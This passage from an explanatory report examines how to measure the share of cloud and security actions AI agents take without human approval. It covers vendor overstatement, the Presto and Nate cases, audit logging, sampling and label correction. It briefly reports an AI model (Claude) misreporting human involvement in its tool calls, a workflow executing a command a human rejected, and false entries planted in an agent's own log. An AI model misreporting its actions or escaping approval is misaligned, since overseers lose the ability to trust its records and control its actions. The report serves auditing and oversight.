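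Finally, a vendor can overstate how much work its software saved by leaving out reopened cases. If software closes 650 of 1,000 cases and analysts later reopen 50, the autonomy share is still 65%, because all 650 closures took effect without approval. But a claim about work saved should count at most 600 cases.

Reopened cases also include only the mistakes that someone noticed. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that, among computers that live scans found to be infected, security software had already marked 51% as mitigated. This is a good reason not to treat "mitigated" as "safe", but 51% is not the label's error rate, which depends on how many computers the software marked as mitigated in total. If the scans found 100 infected computers, 51 of them would have been wrongly marked. The error rate would be about 0.5% if the software had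 marked 10,000 computers as mitigated, but 85% if it had marked only 60.

### Agent washing

Companies often market existing products as AI agents even though the products lack substantial agentic capabilities. Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to both buyers and makers of technology, calls this "agent washing". Its examples are AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps in office programs). Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claim to sell agentic AI actually do.

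The 130 can't be treated as a measurement, because Gartner's announcement gives no list of the vendors, no test that they passed and no count of how many Gartner examined. The announcement also includes a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% of whom reported that their organizations had made significant investments in agentic AI and 42% conservative ones. The poll was about spending, so it doesn't help establish how many vendors are real. The estimate also covers every industry and counts companies rather than customers. If the 130 include the largest vendors, most customers could be using genuine agents even though most vendors don't sell them.

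Gartner has a commercial interest in the subject. Its advice is worth more when a market is confusing, and it uses the announcement to direct clients to a further report and promote its conferences. Vendors also use its research in their marketing. For example, Sangfor, a security vendor, includes a Gartner paper on AI agents for SOCs in a newsletter about its own product. These interests are a reason to see Gartner's method before relying on the estimate, though they don't make it wrong.

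The same announcement contains a forecast that looks like an autonomy share. Gartner predicts that agentic AI will autonomously make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. This seems hard to check, since nobody counts day-to-day work decisions. The 0% also depends on counting only agentic AI, because Meta's deployment pipelines and Google's automatic scaling were making changes without human approval well before 2024.

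Gartner has since applied the warning to security. In its 2026 Hype Cycle, a chart of how expectations about new technologies rise and fall, Gartner places AI SOC agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", according to Dropzone AI. Gartner cautions buyers about various kinds of washing four times in the accompanying report. Dropzone sells one of these agents and can use the warning to promote itself, because Gartner names it as a sample vendor.

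Stellar Cyber's *The AI SOC Agent Hype* describes some competitors' products as chatbots that answer questions about alerts but take no actions, and others as playbook engines whose makers call them "agentic" because the playbooks now include a language model. Stellar Cyber is not a neutral judge of its rivals, but these descriptions are specific enough for a buyer to check.

Relabeling fixed rules as AI can greatly increase the share of actions credited to AI, though the overall autonomy share stays the same because it counts both. On the invented day in the first section, a language model closed 400 of the 2,000 alerts (20%) and fixed rules closed another 900. If the vendor adds a model that writes a one-line summary of each closure and then calls the whole system an AI agent, the AI share rises to 65%, even though fixed rules still determine the outcome of the same 900 alerts.

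### Presto and Nate

In two cases, US authorities have compared a company's claimed rate of automation with what they say its records showed. The companies were Presto, whose customers were restaurants, and Nate, which made a shopping app. Neither sold cloud or security tools.

In September 2022, Presto began installing a version of its product that used its own speech technology. The software turned each driver's spoken order into text. Workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere read the text and entered the order, and the software then spoke a confirmation. The SEC found that this version needed a worker for every order. Presto piloted a more advanced version from June 2023, but workers still had to enter about 70% of that version's orders through at least December.

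Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, so an order typed in by a contractor in the Philippines counted as one without intervention. If the contractors are included, the share of orders completed without human work was 0% for the original version and about 30% in the pilot.

Presto had also reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. Those restaurants used another company's technology, and Presto had not verified that company's data. The SEC faulted Presto for not disclosing whose technology produced the rates. The SEC's order notes that Presto's executives knew people supported the other company's system "to some extent", but it doesn't establish how often, so the actual automation rate could have been high or low. A security firm that resells another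 vendor's AI could make the same mistake by repeating a figure it can't check.

Several Presto executives saw the problem at the time. One wrote in January 2023 that investors did not know the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. The main violation required only negligence, so the order does not establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone.

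The allegations about Nate are more serious, and no court has ruled on them. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of telling investors that AI completed purchases on shopping websites when contract workers were doing so by hand. In February 2020, an investor's employee asked Saniger about the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He answered that the success rate was between 93% and 97%, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers.

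Saniger said the 93% to 97% covered "the automation piece only", excluded problems such as declined credit cards, and assumed that Nate's users represented the whole world. More importantly, the investor had asked about human involvement, and Saniger answered with a success rate, which also counts orders that contractors complete by hand.

The SEC alleges that people completed nearly all orders manually at that time, and that an employee told Saniger in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero". From the fall of 2021, simpler programs called bots completed a significant portion of the purchases. Saniger's presentation to investors had criticized such bots for crashing whenever a shop changed its website. If the allegations are true, Nate first hid human work and then passed off older automation as AI.

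Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges in the same month as the SEC's complaint. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent". It alleges that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard of automation rates and told employees the data was a trade secret. The office also notes that he is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

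| Company | Claimed rate | Rate according to the authorities | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto, own technology | Above 95% "non-intervention" | 0% of orders without a human agent in the original version; about 30% in the pilot | SEC findings from January 2025, settled without admission or denial |
| Nate | 93% to 97% "success" in February 2020 | Virtually no orders completed automatically at that time; "essentially zero" in June 2021 | SEC and criminal allegations from April 2025; not proven |

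Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was scheduled for November 5, according to *The First Real Test* (2026) by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. The firm calls this the first case over AI claims to investors that is heading toward trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would help define how loosely a company can use a word like "automated" before the claim becomes fraud.

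Managed security services, like Presto, use outside staff to do work that the customer doesn't see. "No intervention by your team" is therefore a different claim from "no human intervention," and a buyer should ask which one a percentage refers to. Most providers advertise their analysts, and the comparison with Presto doesn't suggest that any provider is hiding them.

### Cases in 2026

The SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two involved supposed AI trading platforms and the third involved a marketplace for AI models; none involved a security vendor. One of the trading firms allegedly claimed 98% accuracy for its AI signals while making no trades.

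Private lawsuits are increasing faster. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related investor class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. The complaints range from Apple's promotion of a smarter Siri to Oracle's statements about its spending on AI, so the total is a poor measure of how often companies overstate automation.

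MeetingTV, a videoconferencing provider, is suing two security companies, Koi Security and Palo Alto Networks, which recently acquired Koi. According to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*, MeetingTV alleges that Koi published unverified AI conclusions linking MeetingTV to Chinese espionage, partly to show off Koi's AI platform and raise the company's price during acquisition talks. The alleged fault is almost the opposite of Presto's, because MeetingTV claims that Koi involved too few people, not that it hid their involvement. The case also concerns the accuracy of one report, not a rate of automation.

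Regulators could bring a case over a security vendor's claims. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a review for the law firm Holland & Knight, Fleischaker (2026) writes that many of the latest AI cases from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, concern claims made to other businesses. Vendors must support their claims with evidence even when the buyer is a professional. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied misleading marketing material for other firms to use, which could matter to security vendors that sell through resellers.

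Fleischaker also lists recurring problems that the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising, has found in AI claims. Companies advertise features before releasing them, show demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and support productivity claims with users' impressions instead of measurements. Relying on impressions is a particular risk for any automation figure from a customer survey.

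None of the 2026 cases described here tested a security vendor's claimed automation rate against its records. The lack of such a test is weak evidence that the vendors' rates are accurate, because outsiders rarely see the records.

### Why vendors' figures still matter

Vendors hold the only large collections of records about security work. The closure rates from Sophos and from Turcotte and colleagues are based on months of live work, far more evidence than any survey has. Turcotte and colleagues' data covers about 3.1 million alerts.

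A large dataset still has to support the particular claim. SafelyYou, the company in a 2026 advertising decision outside security, had analyzed more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years and submitted peer-reviewed publications. Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* uses the decision to argue that good data does not automatically support a company's claims. Similarly, records of three million alerts can establish a share of closures precisely without showing anything about containment.

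Some vendors publish results that make their products look worse. CrowdStrike's researchers reported that their system lost precision on newer data, and Anthropic reported how often its classifier missed actions that went too far. Companies often leave out such limits when they write for a wider audience, as CrowdStrike did in its article and Sophos did in its July announcement. The most technical version of a claim that a vendor has published is therefore worth reading.

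Vendors also have reason to *understate* autonomy, because many buyers fear it. In Darktrace's survey, 92% said their trust in a defensive AI tool depends on understanding how it makes decisions, which fits with the 74% who were limiting AI's autonomy. Vendors know this, and Sophos' *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering* advises security leaders to look for evidence of human oversight and proof that analysts can easily override the system.

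Stellar Cyber tries to satisfy both kinds of buyer in its trial announcement. It promotes a tool that closes false positives before a person opens them, then ends by describing its products as "always with the human in the loop". If that phrase had its usual meaning, the tool could not close any alerts by itself.

A firm can lower its autonomy share without changing what its software does. In the first section's hypothetical day, software closed 1,300 of 2,000 alerts, or 65%. If the firm calls those closures "filtering" and counts only the 700 alerts that reached its analysts, the share drops to 0%.

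Vendors' figures can be too low as well as too high. A figure is more likely to be inflated in a pitch about saving labor, and more likely to be understated in a reply to a customer's risk committee. Executives tend to report more autonomy than analysts do, perhaps because they hear the labor-saving pitch more often.

### Telling inflation from honest difference

With counts for each class of action, a reader can calculate how much of a gap comes from the mix of work. Let $w_{1c}$ and $w_{2c}$ be the fractions of each firm's work in class $c$, and $a_{1c}$ and $a_{2c}$ the autonomy shares within that class. A bar marks the average of the two firms' values. Then the gap between the overall shares $S_1$ and $S_2$ is

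$$S_1 - S_2 = \sum_c (w_{1c} - w_{2c})\,\bar{a}_c + \sum_c (a_{1c} - a_{2c})\,\bar{w}_c$$

The first sum is the part of the gap due to different work, and the second is the part due to different rates on the same kind of work.

Suppose one vendor's software handles 95% of low-impact and 20% of high-impact actions alone, and 90% of its work is low-impact. Its overall share is 87.5%. The second firm from the start of this section has rates of 90% and 5%, with 40% low-impact work, so its share is 39%. The difference in the mix of work accounts for 40 points of the 48.5-point gap, leaving 8.5 for the vendor to explain. Different customer settings might be the reason, which the vendor could check by listing the settings in force during the period. If the settings are the same, the two firms are probably defining actions or approval differently, or one of the counts is wrong.

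Hidden human work is harder to find because it can make every published count look better. Contracts and staffing records would help most. Prosecutors allege that Nate used hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines, which would have been difficult to explain if AI were completing nearly all of the purchases. Timing can also help, because a human team usually slows down when work piles up or a shift ends, while software mostly keeps the same pace. This isn't conclusive, since overloaded software can slow down too and a well-staffed team may not.

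A buyer's test may prove nothing if the vendor knows who is testing. An employee of one Nate investor successfully bought something through the app. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. A fair test would use ordinary accounts that the vendor can't recognize.

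Dates can show whether a vendor has relabeled older automation as AI. If a rule that closes alerts is older than the AI product and still makes the decision, the closure should be counted as the rule's, even if the vendor markets it as AI. A buyer can also ask the vendor to switch off the language model for a day. If the same kinds of alerts still close, the model wasn't making those decisions.

None of these checks can show whether a firm exaggerated on purpose. The best evidence of intent is the figure the firm was using internally when it made the public claim. If engineers and advertisements use the same number, the vendor may still have chosen a poor definition, but it is at least reporting what it believes. In October 2022, Presto executives were discussing how the terms could mislead people, but the company did not explain its reliance on human workers in detail until a year later,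 after it had learned of the SEC's investigation.

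## What an independent measurement program would need

US authorities could compare Presto's and Nate's claims with the companies' records because they have the legal power to demand those records. Nobody appears to have used such a power to measure cloud and security actions across many firms. A program that did so would need agreed definitions, a sample of firms that vendors did not choose, and auditors who can read the raw logs.

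### A claim that someone can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what a claim about an AI agent must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" specifies none of these. In Zhao's invented example, an auditor narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway keep separate logs, which the auditor compares.

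One email went to a press address after someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the approval server had no record of it. If that server's log is complete, the email disproves the claim that every delivered email was approved through the server. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to match every delivery to an approval and show that the gateway's log is complete.

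A published autonomy share needs the same specification. Missing records distort the share, though one stray email won't overturn it. If an agent's log contains 100 containment actions, 20 of them autonomous, the share appears to be 20%. If a network gateway recorded another 25 that the log omits, all without human approval, the share is actually 36% (45 of 125).

### Classes of action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer chains of work, and recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A measurement program could sort actions in a similar way, and the list below shows one possible version.

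| Class | Harm if the action is wrong | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantining an email | One message arrives late | In seconds |
| Adding or removing server capacity | Higher costs or a slow service | Usually in minutes |
| Isolating a laptop or disabling an ordinary account | One person cannot work | In minutes or hours |
| Closing an alert | An attacker may stay inside the network | Reopening takes seconds, but the attacker has had more time |
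| Isolating a production server or changing administrator permissions | A service stops, or an attacker gains control | In minutes or days |
| Deleting data or a whole environment | Permanent loss | Only with a working backup |

Firms should have to show that an action is reversible. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes measuring rollback success, the share of reversible actions that people can undo within a stated time. A firm that restores 45 of 50 isolated servers within its one-hour limit scores 90%. Isolating the other five caused more disruption than the label "reversible" suggests.

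The program should also publish the share of whole cases completed without human approval, not just the share of actions. In a study of purchasing records, *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) found that the share of steps suitable for automation was well above the share of cases that software could finish from start to end. If a case has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of running without a person, only about 60% of such cases will run from start to end without one.

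### The record for each action

For each action, the program would need at least:

- the person, fixed rule or AI model that chose it, with the version of the rule or model
- the exact operation and its target
- the person who approved it, if anyone did, with the time and the text of the request
- the time it took effect
- any reversal, with its time and who made it
- the case it belonged to

When logging an action, it is easy to overlook its exact target. Zhao examines a September 2026 draft standard from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, for identifying AI agents. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but omit details such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields might contain "disable account" without naming the account, so an auditor could not tell whether an analyst had approved disabling that particular account.

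The record also has to show whether the approval controlled what happened. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft control system where a user selects "Reject" and the workflow sends the command anyway, so the log contains a human decision that had no effect. An auditor could find such cases by comparing the proposed change with the executed one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, includes both changes in its minimum audit record.

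The program should compare each agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, such as the cloud provider's audit records, because even a signed log can be missing entries. Software can link each entry to the one before it with a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which makes later edits visible but doesn't reveal entries that were never written. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

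### Choosing the firms

Official business surveys offer a good model for choosing firms. A national statistics office keeps a register of companies and draws a random sample from it, usually with separate groups for large and small firms. Some of these surveys are compulsory, such as the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which has included questions on AI. The law also requires the bureau to keep each firm's answers confidential. Managers' answers would still have the weaknesses of the surveys discussed earlier, so the program should use the same sampling and legal protections but collect logs instead.

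Compulsory participation matters because firms that volunteer may differ from those that refuse. Suppose 60% of the sampled firms take part, and 30% of their containment actions are autonomous. If every firm takes the same number of containment actions, the autonomous share for the whole sample could be from 18%, if none of the refusing firms' actions are autonomous, to 58%, if all of them are. Collecting more data from the volunteers would not narrow that range.

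The sample also has to include the outside providers that the chosen firms use. Otherwise the program would miss every alert that an MDR provider closes on its own platform.

Within the sampled firms, auditors should label enough actions from each class, including the rare ones. They can then combine the results with a stratified estimate, which is the first section's weighted average with sampled shares in place of full counts:

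$$\hat{S} = \sum_c W_c\,\hat{a}_c$$

Here $W_c$ is class $c$'s fraction of all actions, and $\hat{a}_c$ is its autonomy share in the auditors' sample. Suppose auditors label 500 actions from each of three classes.

| Class | Fraction of all actions | Autonomous in the sample | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantining an email | 90% | 490 of 500 (98%) | 88.2 points |
| Resolving an alert | 9% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 5.4 points |
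| Containment | 1% | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.2 points |
| All | 100% | | 93.8% |

Pooling the three samples would give 890 of 1,500, or 59%, but this figure depends on how many actions the auditors sampled from each class. A random sample of 1,500 actions from the whole population would avoid this problem, but it would contain only about 15 containment actions. If the actions were independent, the margin of error for containment would be about 20 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for a sample of 500 containment actions.

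Email dominates the total, as it did on the invented day, so the program should publish the three class shares rather than lead with the 93.8%. The formula is more useful within a class. For example, if large firms carry out 80% of isolations and 40% of theirs are autonomous, and small firms carry out the other 20% and 10% of theirs are autonomous, the share for all isolations is $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 34%.

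### Why more firms matter more than more logs

Actions from one firm tend to resemble each other because the same settings and staff produced them. A thousand actions from one firm therefore reveal much less about the sector than a thousand actions from a thousand firms. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of actions, $m$ is the number from each firm, and $\rho$ is the correlation between actions within a firm. If $\rho$ is 0, two actions from the same firm are no more alike than two from different firms. If $\rho$ is 1, each firm's actions are either all autonomous or all approved.

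The table uses a correlation of 0.2 and a true share of 50%.

| Firms | Actions from each | Actions to label | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 | ±6.3 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 249 | ±6.2 points |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 250 | ±6.2 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 2,404 | ±2.0 points |

50,000 actions from 50 firms provide about as much information as 250 independent actions, and doubling the logs from each firm adds almost no information. Treating the 50,000 as independent would give a margin of error of 0.4 points, which is far too small. Labeling the same number of actions across 500 firms would provide nearly ten times as much information.

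The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the program would need a pilot to measure the real value for each class. It could be much higher for containment. If one switch determines whether a firm's software isolates laptops automatically, nearly all of that firm's isolations will be automatic or nearly all will have human approval, and 50 firms will provide little more than 50 independent observations. Firms that share an MDR provider may also share its settings, so a sample of 50 firms with three providers between them could provide even fewer.

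### Correcting for wrong labels

Whoever labels the actions will make mistakes, for instance by missing an approval that an analyst gave by phone. If auditors know how often this happens, they can correct the result. They need two numbers:

- *Sensitivity* is the fraction of truly autonomous actions that the labelers marked as autonomous.
- *Specificity* is the fraction of truly human-approved actions that the labelers marked as human-approved.

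The observed share contains the autonomous actions that the labelers found, plus the approved actions that they wrongly marked as autonomous. If $p$ is the true share, then

$$\text{observed share} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose labelers mark 60% of containment actions as autonomous. Auditors then take a random subsample, interview the staff involved, search other channels for approvals, and establish what happened in 400 cases. Of 200 truly autonomous actions, the labelers had marked 190 correctly, so sensitivity is 0.95. Of 200 approved actions, they had marked 160 correctly, so specificity is 0.80. The corrected share is $(0.60 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 - 1)$, or about 53%.

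This means about 533 of the 1,000 actions were autonomous, and the labelers found 507 of them. They also wrongly marked 93 of the 467 approved actions as autonomous, so they counted 600 in total.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. If specificity were 0.75, the corrected share would be 50%, and if it were 0.85, the share would be 56%. With only 200 approved actions in the subsample, either value is plausible. Error rates from one class may also be wrong for another. If labelers mark 10% of server deletions as autonomous, applying the containment error rates gives a corrected share of minus 13%. A negative result usually means that the labelers were more accurate on the new class, in this case deletions, perhaps because engineers approve them in a ticketing system and not by phone.

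Errors can also go the other way, which lowers sensitivity. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, for example, Claude reported human involvement where there was none.

### Who should check the labels

An AI model could label far more actions than people could, but it may share blind spots with the agent whose log it reads. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how many AI components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator might earn a 3 for control, but the overall grade would be 0 if that auditor labeled the logs with the same model that runs the agent.

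Adding more AI labelers helps little if they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula for effective sample size to auditors and find that, when the correlation between auditors is 0.5, any number of them is equivalent to at most two independent auditors. People should therefore relabel the subsample, though people and models may miss some of the same difficult cases.

Auditors also need to know what is missing from each log. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A valid signature on such a record would prove nothing about the rest of the page. A security console that exports only the first 10,000 rows would create the same problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record show whether collection finished, what population it came from,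 and what was excluded and why.

### Measures that researchers have proposed

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give a third party a working copy of its agent, with evidence that the agent acts at or below a certain level of autonomy. The third party would first test the agent working alone. If the agent didn't complete enough tasks, a person would help a little more in each round until it did. The third party would then certify a maximum level of autonomy, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or working environment changed.

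A buyer could learn from a certificate how much supervision a product needs, but like any autonomy level, it would not show the share of actions taken without approval. The test also mixes autonomy with skill, so a poor agent that runs unsupervised at a careless company might get a low level because it needs help to pass. Renewal would also be a burden for products that change every few weeks.

Inspecting an agent's code takes fewer resources because nobody has to run it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for AI agents. Three researchers rated what actions each application could take, where it ran, how its agents interacted, when it consulted a person, and what it logged. Seven of the ten received the highest autonomy rating on consulting a person.

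The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). For the actions an application could take, kappa was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools of their own. Code inspection also can't show whether a person approved a given action. AutoGen can ask for human input after every step, but even then a developer can configure it to continue automatically if nobody answers. The program could inspect code to confirm a firm's settings, but it would still need logs to count the actions taken without approval.

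*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes measuring how deeply a workforce uses AI from the records that AI products already keep. The method counts sessions that people start. It excludes agents that run on schedules or triggers, because people start fewer sessions both when they successfully delegate to those agents and when they give up on the product. The excluded agents account for much of what a SOC or cloud team automates.

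Young's more useful idea for this purpose is to record how each piece of an agent's work ended: whether it finished without review, or a person accepted, overrode or abandoned it, or received it as an escalation. If unreviewed work becomes more common while reviews become rarer, people may have stopped examining the output. Young has not implemented these categories and found no published base rate to calibrate them. The program would also need to record when each override occurred and when the action took effect, to show which came first.

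Armesto and Kolb suggest measures to complement the autonomy share. *Review burden* (they call it ratification burden) is the average human review time, in seconds, per authorized action. *Escalation recall* is the share of cases needing a person in which the software asked before acting. Suppose a SOC's software takes 400 containment actions, and policy requires approval for 100 of them. The software requests approval for 90, which analysts grant, and takes the other 10 without asking. The autonomy share is 310 of 400, or 77.5%, but escalation recall is 90%. If each review takes two minutes, the review burden is about 28 seconds for each of the 390 authorized actions.

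The 10 skipped requests are more worrying than the 300 actions that policy allowed software to take alone, but the autonomy share does not distinguish between them. A very low review burden might also mean that analysts are approving requests without reading them. Armesto and Kolb offer no data, and both are executives at a company that develops AI products, so the program would have to test whether these measures work in practice.

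### Lessons from self-driving cars

California has collected a similar figure for self-driving cars. The state required companies testing them on its public roads to report each year how many miles the cars drove in autonomous mode and how often that mode disengaged because of a failure or a safety concern. Every company with a testing permit had to report, so none could publish only its best year, and readers could use the mileage to calculate the rate of disengagements per mile.

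But the rates were a poor way to compare companies. One company might test on crowded city streets and another on quiet suburban roads. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and a cautious driver who took over early could make the technology look worse. A low rate could mean the car drove well or the driver was not paying enough attention. A cloud or security program would face the same ambiguity, which is a good reason to publish results by class and to measure the quality of approvals separately.

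The reports also covered testing but not commercial service, so coverage could shrink as a successful product moved out of testing. A program that measured only vendor trials or newly launched features would have the same flaw.

### Who could run or compel it

A measurement program might draw legal power from Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. An amending law postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

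Even then, the duty may not apply to most security software. For critical infrastructure, the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component, and its Recital 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Many cloud tools are probably outside this category too. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave out systems that only optimize performance, efficiency or cost, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. However, the Commission lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as an example of a covered system.

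The infrastructure rules therefore probably do not require logging for an agent that isolates laptops or adjusts server memory, though such an agent could count as high-risk for some other reason. Article 12 also does not require firms to publish the share of actions taken without human approval, and Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent.

US standards work is at an earlier stage. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step. Its August draft on evaluation warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. Zhao has proposed that NIST's templates record what decides whether an action takes effect. That would help a program compare firms, but a template alone would not compel them to give access to their logs.

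The audit commitments that US companies made in 2026 concern AI developers more than the firms that use their systems. An auditor could examine a developer's model thoroughly without learning how many accounts a bank's software disabled overnight.

Contracts are probably the easiest place to start. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether an auditor of the buyer's choosing can obtain it. A large buyer or an insurer could make that access a condition of doing business. A university or public research body could then run a pilot with perhaps 50 firms, enough to test the definitions and estimate the correlation within firms and the labelers' error rates. But the firms would be volunteers, so an unbiased figure for the sector would probably require a statistics office or a regulator with the power to demand logs.

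### Confidentiality, attackers, cost and gaming

Firms will object that raw logs contain customers' names, employees' activity and details of past attacks. Auditors could work inside each firm's systems and take away only labels and counts. The published results could combine or withhold groups that might identify a firm, as statistics offices do. Requiring a minimum number of firms in each group is not always enough, because if one of ten firms carries out 95% of the isolations, the group's share is practically that firm's own figure. Young's method reports only on groups of employees, with a proposed minimum of 50 users. Such a rule would also help prevent the program from being used to monitor individual analysts.

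Publication could help attackers if it revealed one firm's settings. Someone who knew that a hospital's software isolates any computer with a severity score above 80 could try to trigger false alarms to take computers offline, or keep an attack below the threshold. An annual share for all hospitals combined would be much less useful to an attacker, especially if the program waited several months to publish it and never released thresholds.

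The cost depends heavily on the design. At three minutes per action, labeling 50,000 actions takes 2,500 hours. With 50 firms and a within-firm correlation of 0.2, labeling 100 actions from each firm instead of 1,000 saves 2,250 of those hours and widens the margin of error by only about 0.1 percentage points. Gaining access to each firm may cost more than the labeling, and nobody can estimate that cost accurately without a pilot. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed records of what agents may do, includes a plan to measure how long an independent checker needs to verify a million log records, but has no results yet.

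Gaming is harder to prevent, since firms could have reasons to push the share in either direction. A firm that wanted a low share could ask an analyst to approve 500 isolations with one click, which would count as approval under the definition used here if the request named every computer. The program could discourage this by publishing review times alongside the shares, and could test reviewers with harmless but dangerous-looking requests, as Anthropic did. A firm that wanted a high share could split one automatic change into hundreds of small ones, which is another reason to count cases as well as actions. Auditors should choose the measurement period after it has ended, so that firms cannot change their settings only while they are being measured.
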